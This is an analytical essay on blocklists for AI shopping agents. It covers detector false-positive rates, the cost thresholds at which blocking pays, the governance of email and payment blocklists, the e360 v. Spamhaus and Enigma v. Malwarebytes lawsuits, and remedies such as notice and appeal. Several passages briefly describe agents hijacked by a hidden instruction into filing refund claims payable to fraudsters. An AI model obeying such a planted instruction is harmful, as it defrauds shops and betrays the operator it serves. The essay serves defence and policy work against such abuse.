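Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many agents when it checks a large number of harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million agents are bad, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 0.5% of the rest.

- It flags 900 of the 1,000 bad agents.
- It also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless agents.
- Of the 5,895 agents it flags, only 900, or 15%, are bad.

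An automatic block on every flagged agent would therefore hit more than five harmless agents for each bad one. In general, the probability that a flagged agent is bad is

P = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)),

where b is the share of all agents that are bad, s is the share of bad agents the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless agents it wrongly flags.

Catching all the bad agents would raise this probability only from 15% to 17%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless agents instead of 0.5%, about half of the flagged agents would be bad. This probability also depends on where the detector is used. At a shop that fraudsters target so heavily that 1% of visiting agents are bad, about 65% of the agents the original detector flagged would be bad.

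A second check on the flagged agents can help even more. If it has the same error rates as the first and the two checks make their mistakes independently, it will flag 810 of the bad agents and only about 25 of the harmless ones, so 97% of the agents flagged twice will be bad.

### When is a block worth it?

Whether a 15% probability justifies a block depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an agent is bad, W the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless agent, and M the cost of a miss, which means letting a bad agent in. Blocking costs (1 − p)W on average, and letting the agent in costs pM. Blocking is cheaper when

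(1 − p)W < pM, or p > W / (W + M).

Suppose a bad agent collects two false refunds of $30 before the shop's staff notice, so a miss costs $60. If the shop loses $20 in profit when it turns away a harmless agent, it should block an agent only when the chance that the agent is bad is above 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. A flag that is right 15% of the time isn't enough. If a bad agent could steal $600, the threshold would fall to about 3%, and the shop should block on that same flag.

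This calculation includes only the shop's losses. If a wrong block also costs the travel company $100, because its staff have to find the goods elsewhere, W rises to $120 and the threshold to 67%. A shop that ignores other people's losses will block too readily.

#### Rate limits, checks and human approval

Instead of blocking a flagged agent or letting it in, a shop could limit it to one refund claim. This would halve the loss from a bad agent and might cost a harmless one's operator $1 in delay. A clerk could also review each flagged agent's claims by hand. Suppose this takes six minutes per agent, costs $3 and stops 90% of the fraud. The table shows the average cost of each response per flagged agent, assuming that letting in a bad agent costs $60 and blocking a harmless one costs $20.

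| Response | 2% chance the agent is bad | 5% | 15% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it in | $1.20 | $3.00 | $9.00 | $58.20 |
| Limit its claims | $1.58 | $2.45 | $5.35 | $29.13 |
| Have a clerk approve claims | $3.12 | $3.30 | $3.90 | $8.82 |
| Block it | $19.60 | $19.00 | $17.00 | $0.60 |

At 15%, approval by a clerk costs less than half as much as letting the agent in and less than a quarter as much as blocking it. With approval available, blocking is cheapest only above about 65%, instead of 25%. Rate limits are cheapest between about 3% and 9%.

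Human approval is hard to scale. Checking all 5,895 flagged agents would take about 590 hours, and a clerk who finds most claims honest may start approving them without looking. An automatic rule that refunds go only to the buyer can work better because it stops the fraud even when nobody has flagged the agent. A clerk then has to handle only the exceptions.

The seriousness of the attack should also affect the choice. Ramanathan and colleagues advise network operators to block every listed address during a flood of hostile traffic, even if some innocent users lose access. For spam, they recommend greylisting shared addresses, which means temporarily refusing their messages. Normal mail servers automatically try again later, so an honest sender's message is delayed rather than lost.

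### Blocking a model or a hosting platform

By the same rule, blocking an entire model version is rarely worthwhile. Suppose 10,000 deployments of one model version visit a group of shops, and fraudsters have hijacked three of the deployments. Any one deployment has a 0.03% chance of being hijacked, far below the 25% threshold. Blocking the model version would prevent $180 in false refunds but cost the shops about $200,000 in lost profit.

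Those figures don't include the people who depend on the other 9,997 deployments. A blind customer may use an agent because the shop's website doesn't work with her screen reader. A clinic's agent may reorder gloves when the stock runs low. Neither customer chose the model with the shop's blocklist in mind, and some customers may not know which model their agent uses.

Blocking a model makes more sense if each bad agent could do enormous damage. If missing a bad agent cost $100,000 and a wrong block still cost $20, the threshold for blocking would be 0.02%, so three hijacked agents in 10,000 would be enough. The probability that an agent is hijacked could also rise quickly if a new hidden instruction worked on every copy of the model. Even then, shops could refuse only the dangerous action, such as redirecting a refund, until the developer fixed the model.

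Blocking a hosting platform would affect agents that use many different models. The hosting company Contabo advertises a one-click setup for AI agents on its page about its UCEPROTECT listing. If shops refused visitors from every network on a list like UCEPROTECT's Level 3, one badly run agent at such a company could get everyone else on its network blocked.

A list operator might deliberately block an entire hosting company to put pressure on it, because the company can stop an agent that a shop can only turn away. But the pressure would fall mainly on small hosting companies, since few shops could realistically refuse everything that runs at Amazon. Small agent operators who had chosen a cheap host would lose access, while a fraudster could move to a large platform and hide among its customers.

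Hosting companies can reduce the damage by giving each customer a separate signing key, as Amazon planned for its browser service. The hosting company would have to stop a customer from getting a new key after each offence. Otherwise, the shop would soon have to choose again between blocking the whole platform and blocking nothing.

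## Who may add and remove entries, and who answers for mistakes?

The organisation that runs a blocklist usually decides what goes on it and what comes off. It rarely seems to pay damages for its mistakes, because subscribers do the blocking and the blocked party has trouble proving its losses. An email marketing company that sued Spamhaus won $11.7 million by default in 2006 but ended up with three dollars. US courts have been less protective of companies that label a competitor's product a threat. Many of the companies best placed to report a misbehaving AI agent sell agents themselves, so they may also get less protection.

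### Four ways to run a list

Suppose the first shop reports the travel company's agent, and the agent ends up on a blocklist. The travel company's chances of getting the agent removed depend partly on who runs the list.

Spamhaus, a private expert body, says its researchers compile its lists with help from machine learning, and that each list has its own criteria. Internet providers can also list ranges of their own addresses that should never send email directly. Some entries come before any misconduct. For example, Spamhaus lists every newly registered domain for 24 hours, because honest owners rarely send email that soon. A list that treated AI agents the same way would shut out every new agent on its first day. A listed sender can look up its address on Spamhaus' website and request removal for free, but Spamhaus decides whether to grant it.

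An open network can have a closed blocklist. On IPFS, a network whose members store and pass on each other's files, operators can use the Bad Bits list to avoid serving files that people have reported for copyright infringement, malware or other reasons. *Blocklist Requirements & Governance*, an early draft of a plan for a better system, describes operators' complaints that Bad Bits is one big list and that they can't tell how it is made or how to appeal. The draft recommends many independent lists instead, each with a single purpose, a contact and a documented appeals process. That process can be "no appeals", as long as subscribers know about it.

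In an industry consortium, the members supply the entries. SAFE promises neutral governance but has yet to show how it would work in a dispute. The nearest working example is Mastercard's MATCH list, to which banks add merchants whose contracts they have ended. Mastercard is a single company, but the banks in its network compete with each other and rely on each other's entries, much as consortium members would.

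A public authority can force everyone to obey its list, as Italy's communications regulator does with Piracy Shield. The owner of a listed website can challenge the authority in court, but has to find out about the entry first, and the Piracy Shield list is not public.

| Arrangement | Who lists | Who removes | What the accused learns | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private expert body (Spamhaus) | Its researchers and software; internet providers, for their own addresses | Spamhaus, on request or when the entry expires | Which list it is on, if it checks | Customers who buy the data |
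| Open community (Bad Bits) | Protocol Labs, the company that receives the reports | Unclear | Little | Protocol Labs and the operators who apply the list |
| Industry network (MATCH) | The bank that ended the merchant's contract | Usually Mastercard, at that bank's request, or after five years | A reason code, if the bank passes it on | The banks and Mastercard |
| Public authority (Piracy Shield) | Copyright holders | The regulator or a court | Probably nothing until the site stops working | The regulator and the internet providers |

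None of these arrangements gives the accused a say before the entry takes effect. A hearing would be too slow to stop an agent that reaches its next victim within an hour, so the accused has to rely on what happens after the entry is made.

### What RFC 6471 asks of list operators

The fullest guidance on these questions is RFC 6471, which Lewis and Sergeant wrote for email blocklists when more than 700 public lists were running. The RFC, part of the series in which internet engineers publish standards and advice, makes five main demands of list operators.

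- Publish the criteria for adding and removing entries, and follow them. List operators may choose any criteria they like. They may even list people who have insulted them, provided they disclose this.
- Record the reasons for each entry, preferably in public. A list operator can hold back details that would help spammers, such as the location of a spamtrap.
- Let most entries expire.
- Offer a private way to request removal. List operators should reply within two days and must reply within seven. They must not charge for removal or use their own list to block the requests.
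- Close down in an orderly way, without suddenly blocking everyone.

RFC 6471 is unenforced advice. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) led with its recommendation that mail administrators avoid lists that charge for removal. Nine years later, UCEPROTECT was still selling fast removal. AHBL and rbl.iprange.net ignored the advice on shutting down a list, while SORBS closed carefully. Most operators in the HADES experiment did let their entries expire. There seems to be no systematic survey of how quickly list operators answer removal requests.

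A list operator can follow all of this advice and still list innocent parties. The HADES researchers' servers were harmless, but they sent mail to spamtraps, which is an ordinary criterion for listing. Published criteria help an accused party show that the operator broke its own rules, but they don't help when the rule itself is bad.

### "We only publish opinions"

List operators often answer complaints by saying that they only publish opinions and subscribers do the blocking. Lewis and Sergeant agree, noting that a list without subscribers blocks nothing, and they hold the mail administrator who chose the list responsible for each refused message. Judge Hamilton (2011), in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, agreed with the factual part: "Spamhaus itself did not actually block any email." But he was explaining why Spamhaus' staff were unlikely to know how many emails a sender had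 lost, not ruling that publishing a list is harmless.

The defence is convincing when subscribers use their own judgement. If the second shop reads the reason for an entry, looks at what the agent is doing and then refuses its refund claim, the shop has made the decision. The list operator can't know what every subscriber will do, and often doesn't know who its subscribers are.

The argument that subscribers decide for themselves whom to block is much less convincing when most of them follow one list automatically. When a Spamhaus listing cut off much of a Chinese provider's email in February 2023, thousands of mail administrators were relying on software that looked up an address and acted on the result, without judging the provider themselves.

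Spamhaus also encourages subscribers to act automatically. In a 2021 post on blocklist myths, it says they can drop 95% of spam or more before their servers accept the message, and that those who consult blocklists only later miss a huge opportunity. An operator that recommends refusing mail because of an entry has a weaker claim to be merely offering an opinion than one that recommends adding a point to a spam score.

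It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The list operator controls how carefully it checks entries and how fast it corrects mistakes, while the subscriber decides whether an entry leads to a refusal or a phone call. For AI agents, this would mean that an operator that advertises automatic blocking should have to check its entries more carefully than one that sends alerts to clerks.

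### e360 v. Spamhaus

In the best-known lawsuit against a blocklist, e360 Insight, an Illinois email marketing company run by David Linhardt, sued Spamhaus in 2006 for listing it as a spammer. It claimed defamation and interference with its existing and future business. Spamhaus, then a British non-profit company, first objected that the court had no authority over it. It later withdrew its answer and stopped defending itself, so the court never tested the opinion defence.

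The court therefore ruled for e360 by default, without deciding whether e360 had sent spam. It awarded $11,715,000 based on Linhardt's sworn statement. The trial court's later ruling, *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, shows that $9,250,000 of this was for work that Linhardt said e360 might have won from prospective customers. Leyden reported in *Court junks 11m judgment against Spamhaus* that the court also barred Spamhaus from listing e360 or Linhardt as a source of spam.

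Spamhaus then changed its mind and appealed. In 2007 the appeals court left the default judgment in place but cancelled the damages and the ban on listing. The court held that Linhardt's statement alone could not establish the damages with reasonable certainty, according to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007).

e360 now only had to show what it had lost, and it did this very badly. Hamilton recounts that Linhardt repeatedly failed to turn up for questioning. The company then raised its claim to about $135 million and named 16 new witnesses after the deadline, so the trial court excluded those witnesses and capped the claim at the original $11.7 million. e360 offered a figure of $122 million shortly before trial and asked for $30 million in its closing argument.

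In 2010 the trial court awarded e360 $27,002. It found that e360 had lost three customers who together paid about $27,000 a month and would probably have stayed for one more month. The other two dollars were token damages for the other two claims. In September 2011 the appeals court reduced the award to three dollars, one for each claim, because the $27,000 was revenue and e360 had given no evidence of its profit.

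Spamhaus (2011) called the outcome of e360's lawsuit a victory, and financially it was. But Spamhaus lost on liability because it didn't defend itself, and it avoided paying because e360 couldn't prove its losses. A company with better evidence of its losses might have recovered much more.

The travel company would also struggle to prove its losses. It would have to show which shops had refused its agent because of the list, and how much more it had paid to buy the goods elsewhere. Spamhaus gave its list away online without recording who used it, so it could not have supplied such information. An agent blocklist could require subscribers to tell a blocked agent which list they relied on, as mail servers often do when they refuse a message.

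### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

In a second case, a company labelled its competitor's products a threat. Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell software that finds malicious programs. For eight years, neither flagged the other's products. In October 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs", and its software began to quarantine Enigma's SpyHunter and RegHunter. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes wanted to take its customers. Malwarebytes replied that it had legitimate reasons to object to the products.

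Malwarebytes relied on Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects companies when they help users block material that the company or the user considers "otherwise objectionable". Congress passed it partly because a court had made an online service liable for what it failed to filter, which discouraged companies from filtering at all. An appeals court ruled in 2009 that makers of security software could claim this protection, and the trial court dismissed Enigma's case on that basis in 2017.

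The appeals court reversed the dismissal in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019). Judge Schroeder wrote that companies do not have "unfettered discretion" to call material objectionable, and that the protection does not cover blocking "driven by anticompetitive animus". Judge Rawlinson dissented because the law's wording is broad and contains no such exception. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

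The trial court then dismissed the case again because it considered Malwarebytes' labels opinions. The appeals court disagreed about two of them. Judge Clifton reasoned in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023) that when a security company calls a program "malicious" or a "threat", customers understand this as a checkable claim that the program is malware. He thought "potentially unwanted" was too vague to be true or false. Judge Bumatay, dissenting, said that all three terms were matters of judgement, and that security companies would now fear a lawsuit whenever a court might disagree with them.

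In June 2024, Judge Davila refused to dismiss *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* a third time (Davila, 2024). Enigma's claims for false advertising, deceptive business practices and interference with its business remain. He had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true, so he didn't decide whether Malwarebytes's labels were false. No published ruling since then seems to have settled that. For now, US law does not automatically shield a company that labels a competitor's product a threat, at least in the western states the Ninth Circuit appeals court covers, where many AI companies are based.

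Goldman argues in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that the courts are badly wrong. False-advertising law applies only to advertising, and Davila found that the labels could count as advertising partly because users saw them in a free trial, next to a button inviting them to upgrade. Goldman objects that the same label would then be advertising before a purchase but not afterwards. He expects security companies to stop flagging competitors' products even when customers need the warning.

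This is a serious drawback, but Enigma's allegations describe the opposite danger. Enigma says an affiliate asked Malwarebytes in 2018 to explain and reconsider its labels, and Malwarebytes neither gave a formal explanation nor changed them. A small company in that position could only sue, and Enigma's lawsuit has already lasted for years.

The 2023 ruling also gives list operators a reason to be vague. Calling an agent "potentially unwanted" carries less legal risk than calling it "malicious", but the accused operator learns almost nothing from the vaguer label. It would be better to publish a precise statement that the list operator can prove, such as "filed a refund claim payable to someone other than the buyer", with the date and the signed request.

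Section 230 may not cover a blocklist of agents. The law protects people who restrict access to objectionable material, such as a program that a user might download. The travel company's agent, however, is a visitor trying to buy luggage tags. A court might treat the agent's requests as material, but this question did not arise in any of the Enigma rulings.

### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

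MATCH is probably the closest commercial parallel to a shared blocklist of agents. To accept cards, a shop needs a contract with an acquirer, a bank or other company that handles its card payments. If an acquirer ends the contract because of fraud, too many disputed payments or certain other problems, it adds the shop to MATCH. Other acquirers check the list before they take on a new shop. They may still accept a listed shop, but many won't.

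The Green Sheet, a trade magazine for the payments industry, explains that Mastercard now calls the list MATCH Pro and keeps each merchant on it for five years. An entry normally comes off sooner only if the acquirer made it in error, or if the merchant was listed for breaking card-security rules and now complies with them. The acquirer that made the entry usually has to request removal. *How to Get off the MATCH List (And Avoid Being Blacklisted Again)*, an article on the web-design site Designerly, adds that a merchant can apply for removal itself on card-security grounds if the acquirer won't, but needs a certificate from a Mastercard-approved examiner.

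Merchants complain that they may learn of an entry only when another acquirer turns them down. Few online shops could survive five years without card payments. A merchant listed by mistake also has to persuade the acquirer that listed it to admit the error, after that acquirer has ended their relationship.

Mastercard's rules on stolen card data are similarly one-sided. Under the *SPME Manual*, Mastercard's decisions about whether a theft occurred and who is responsible are normally "conclusive and are not subject to appeal or review within Mastercard". These decisions apply primarily to banks, but a theft of card data can also put a merchant on MATCH.

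MATCH avoids some problems of other blocklists. Only acquirers can add entries, which keeps out fake reporters. The entries name businesses and their owners, who can't change identity as easily as an agent can change its key. Each entry also has a reason code, so another acquirer can tell a merchant with poor security from one that committed fraud.

But its removal rule would work badly for agents. The travel company could clear its agent's memory in an hour, yet only the first shop could request the entry's removal. The shop would gain nothing from doing so, and it might close within a year or two. Five years is also far too long to keep an entry about software that its operator may replace several times in that time.

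### When competitors judge each other's agents

Many of the companies that see the most agent activity compete for the same customers, and they could make their competitors look worse without lying. Suppose a platform sees ten incidents involving its own agents and ten involving a competitor's. If it reports nine of the competitor's but only two of its own, settling the other eight privately, the competitor will seem to have four and a half times as many problems.

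Companies are already building registries that could have this effect. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* describes Agent Trust, which the credit-reporting company Experian launched in April 2026. Agent Trust links each agent to a verified consumer and continuously scores the agent's behaviour. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which handle traffic for many websites, have joined. Fastly can check an agent before its request reaches a shop's software, so the shop might never know that it had lost a customer.

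theCUBE Research asks what an operator can do when a registry downgrades its agent, and "in whose courtroom". It finds that nobody has built an answer. Its author has a commercial interest, since his company wants to supply the missing records, but the comparison with credit reporting is a useful one. People spent decades getting laws that let them see and dispute their credit files, and the operators of AI agents have nothing equivalent.

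#### Competition law

Under US antitrust law, competitors may exchange safety information, but an agreement to turn away another competitor can be an illegal boycott. Courts generally consider the group's market power and whether it has a good reason for the refusal. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act expressly does not permit boycotts.

Three large developers would take a legal risk if they agreed to refuse a fourth developer's agents. They would be safer if each published what it had seen and every shop decided for itself. But if nearly all shops automatically followed the same list, the fourth developer would be shut out just as completely, and a court might care more about that result than about who decided to block its agents.

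#### Small operators and open models

Small operators are easy to list and have few ways to contest a listing. The companies that sued Spamhaus and Malwarebytes spent years in court, but a hobbyist whose agent saves her $50 a year would not pay for even ten minutes of a lawyer's time. If an appeal takes more money or time than the agent is worth to her, she will give up even when she is obviously right.

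Complaints about open models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to investigate. A closed model runs on its developer's computers or a partner's, so the developer can look into a complaint, but the developer of an open model may not know who runs it and usually has no records of what it did. If a list names an open model, the developer can't answer the accusation, and each operator can plausibly say that somebody else committed the offence. A fair list would let any operator it blocks appeal, including operators outside the consortium that runs it.

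#### Different countries, different lists

The e360 case did not settle which country's courts can judge a blocklist used worldwide. Spamhaus, a British company sued in an American court, had given up its objection to that court's jurisdiction, so the appeals court did not have to decide whether the objection was valid.

theCUBE Research notes that Experian's registry is based in the United States, and expects Chinese and European ones to follow. They will not always agree. An agent that copies prices from competing shops may be legal in one country and illegal in another. If lists copy each other's entries, the strictest country's rules could end up applying everywhere. Each entry should therefore name the law or rule behind it, so that a shop in another country can ignore entries that don't concern it. The authors of the IPFS draft propose separate lists for different reasons, partly because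 they think different bodies should be responsible for each.

### Which remedies would help?

Notifying the accused operator is the easiest remedy and probably the most useful. If the list operator had notified the travel company when it listed the agent, the company could have found and deleted the fraudster's instruction the same day. The notice should include what the agent did and when, when the entry expires, and how to appeal. Advance warning would be unwise because a dishonest operator would use the time to change keys. Some agents have no known operator to notify, so the list also needs a page where anyone can look up an agent.

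An appeal needs a deadline, since a correct answer after six months is of little use to a company whose orders fail every day. Lewis and Sergeant's seven-day limit is reasonable for email but would be expensive for agents. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flagged 4,995 harmless agents out of a million. If all their operators appealed and each case took half an hour, the reviews would take about 2,500 hours, or 62 people working full time for a week.

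Lewis and Sergeant suggest a simpler method for lists that detect abuse quickly: remove any entry on request with "no questions asked". A sender that is still misbehaving will soon be listed again, and the operator avoids most disputes. This would suit agents that cause visible trouble, such as flooding a website with requests, but a fraudulent agent could ask for removal after each false refund claim and cheat several more shops before anyone noticed. An operator could allow one removal on request and then require evidence for the next.

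The deadline also has to apply to the list operator. If the list operator doesn't answer an appeal within seven days, the entry could become a warning that no longer blocks the agent. Attackers might then send thousands of appeals to make the list operator miss its deadlines, so the list should accept an appeal only if the agent's operator signs it with the agent's key or proves its identity another way.

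A public log of changes that the list operator can add to but not delete from would make bias easier to see. For example, if a developer's flags against competitors were overturned 40% of the time and its other flags only 5% of the time, anyone could find that from the log. The log would also reveal entries that were removed soon after the accused became a paying customer. But it can't show whether any single decision was right, and it could keep an accusation public for years after the accused operator was cleared. The list operator should record each reversal next to the original entry and leave out details that would expose a trap or a customer.

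theCUBE Research recommends that whoever supplies the evidence should not also give the verdict. MATCH breaks this rule, because the acquirer both accuses the merchant and controls most removals. For agents, the shop or developer that filed a flag could submit its evidence to a panel that had no stake in the outcome. The panel would need an income, however. If the accused paid, the arrangement would resemble UCEPROTECT's paid removal, and if large developers paid, small operators would doubt its independence. A small levy on all subscribers seems the least bad choice.

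The same levy could compensate operators for wrongful entries. If 500 shops each paid $20 a year, the fund could pay 100 operators $100 each without any of them having to sue. The payments would have to stay small and depend on proof of loss, or people would get their own agents listed to collect the money.

Subscribers can also make their own exceptions, which the IPFS draft describes as essential. A shop that has sold to the travel company for years could keep accepting its orders during the appeal. The shop would only have to change one setting in its software, and it wouldn't need anyone's permission. But most small shops will keep the default settings, and a shop is unlikely to make an exception for an operator it has never dealt with.
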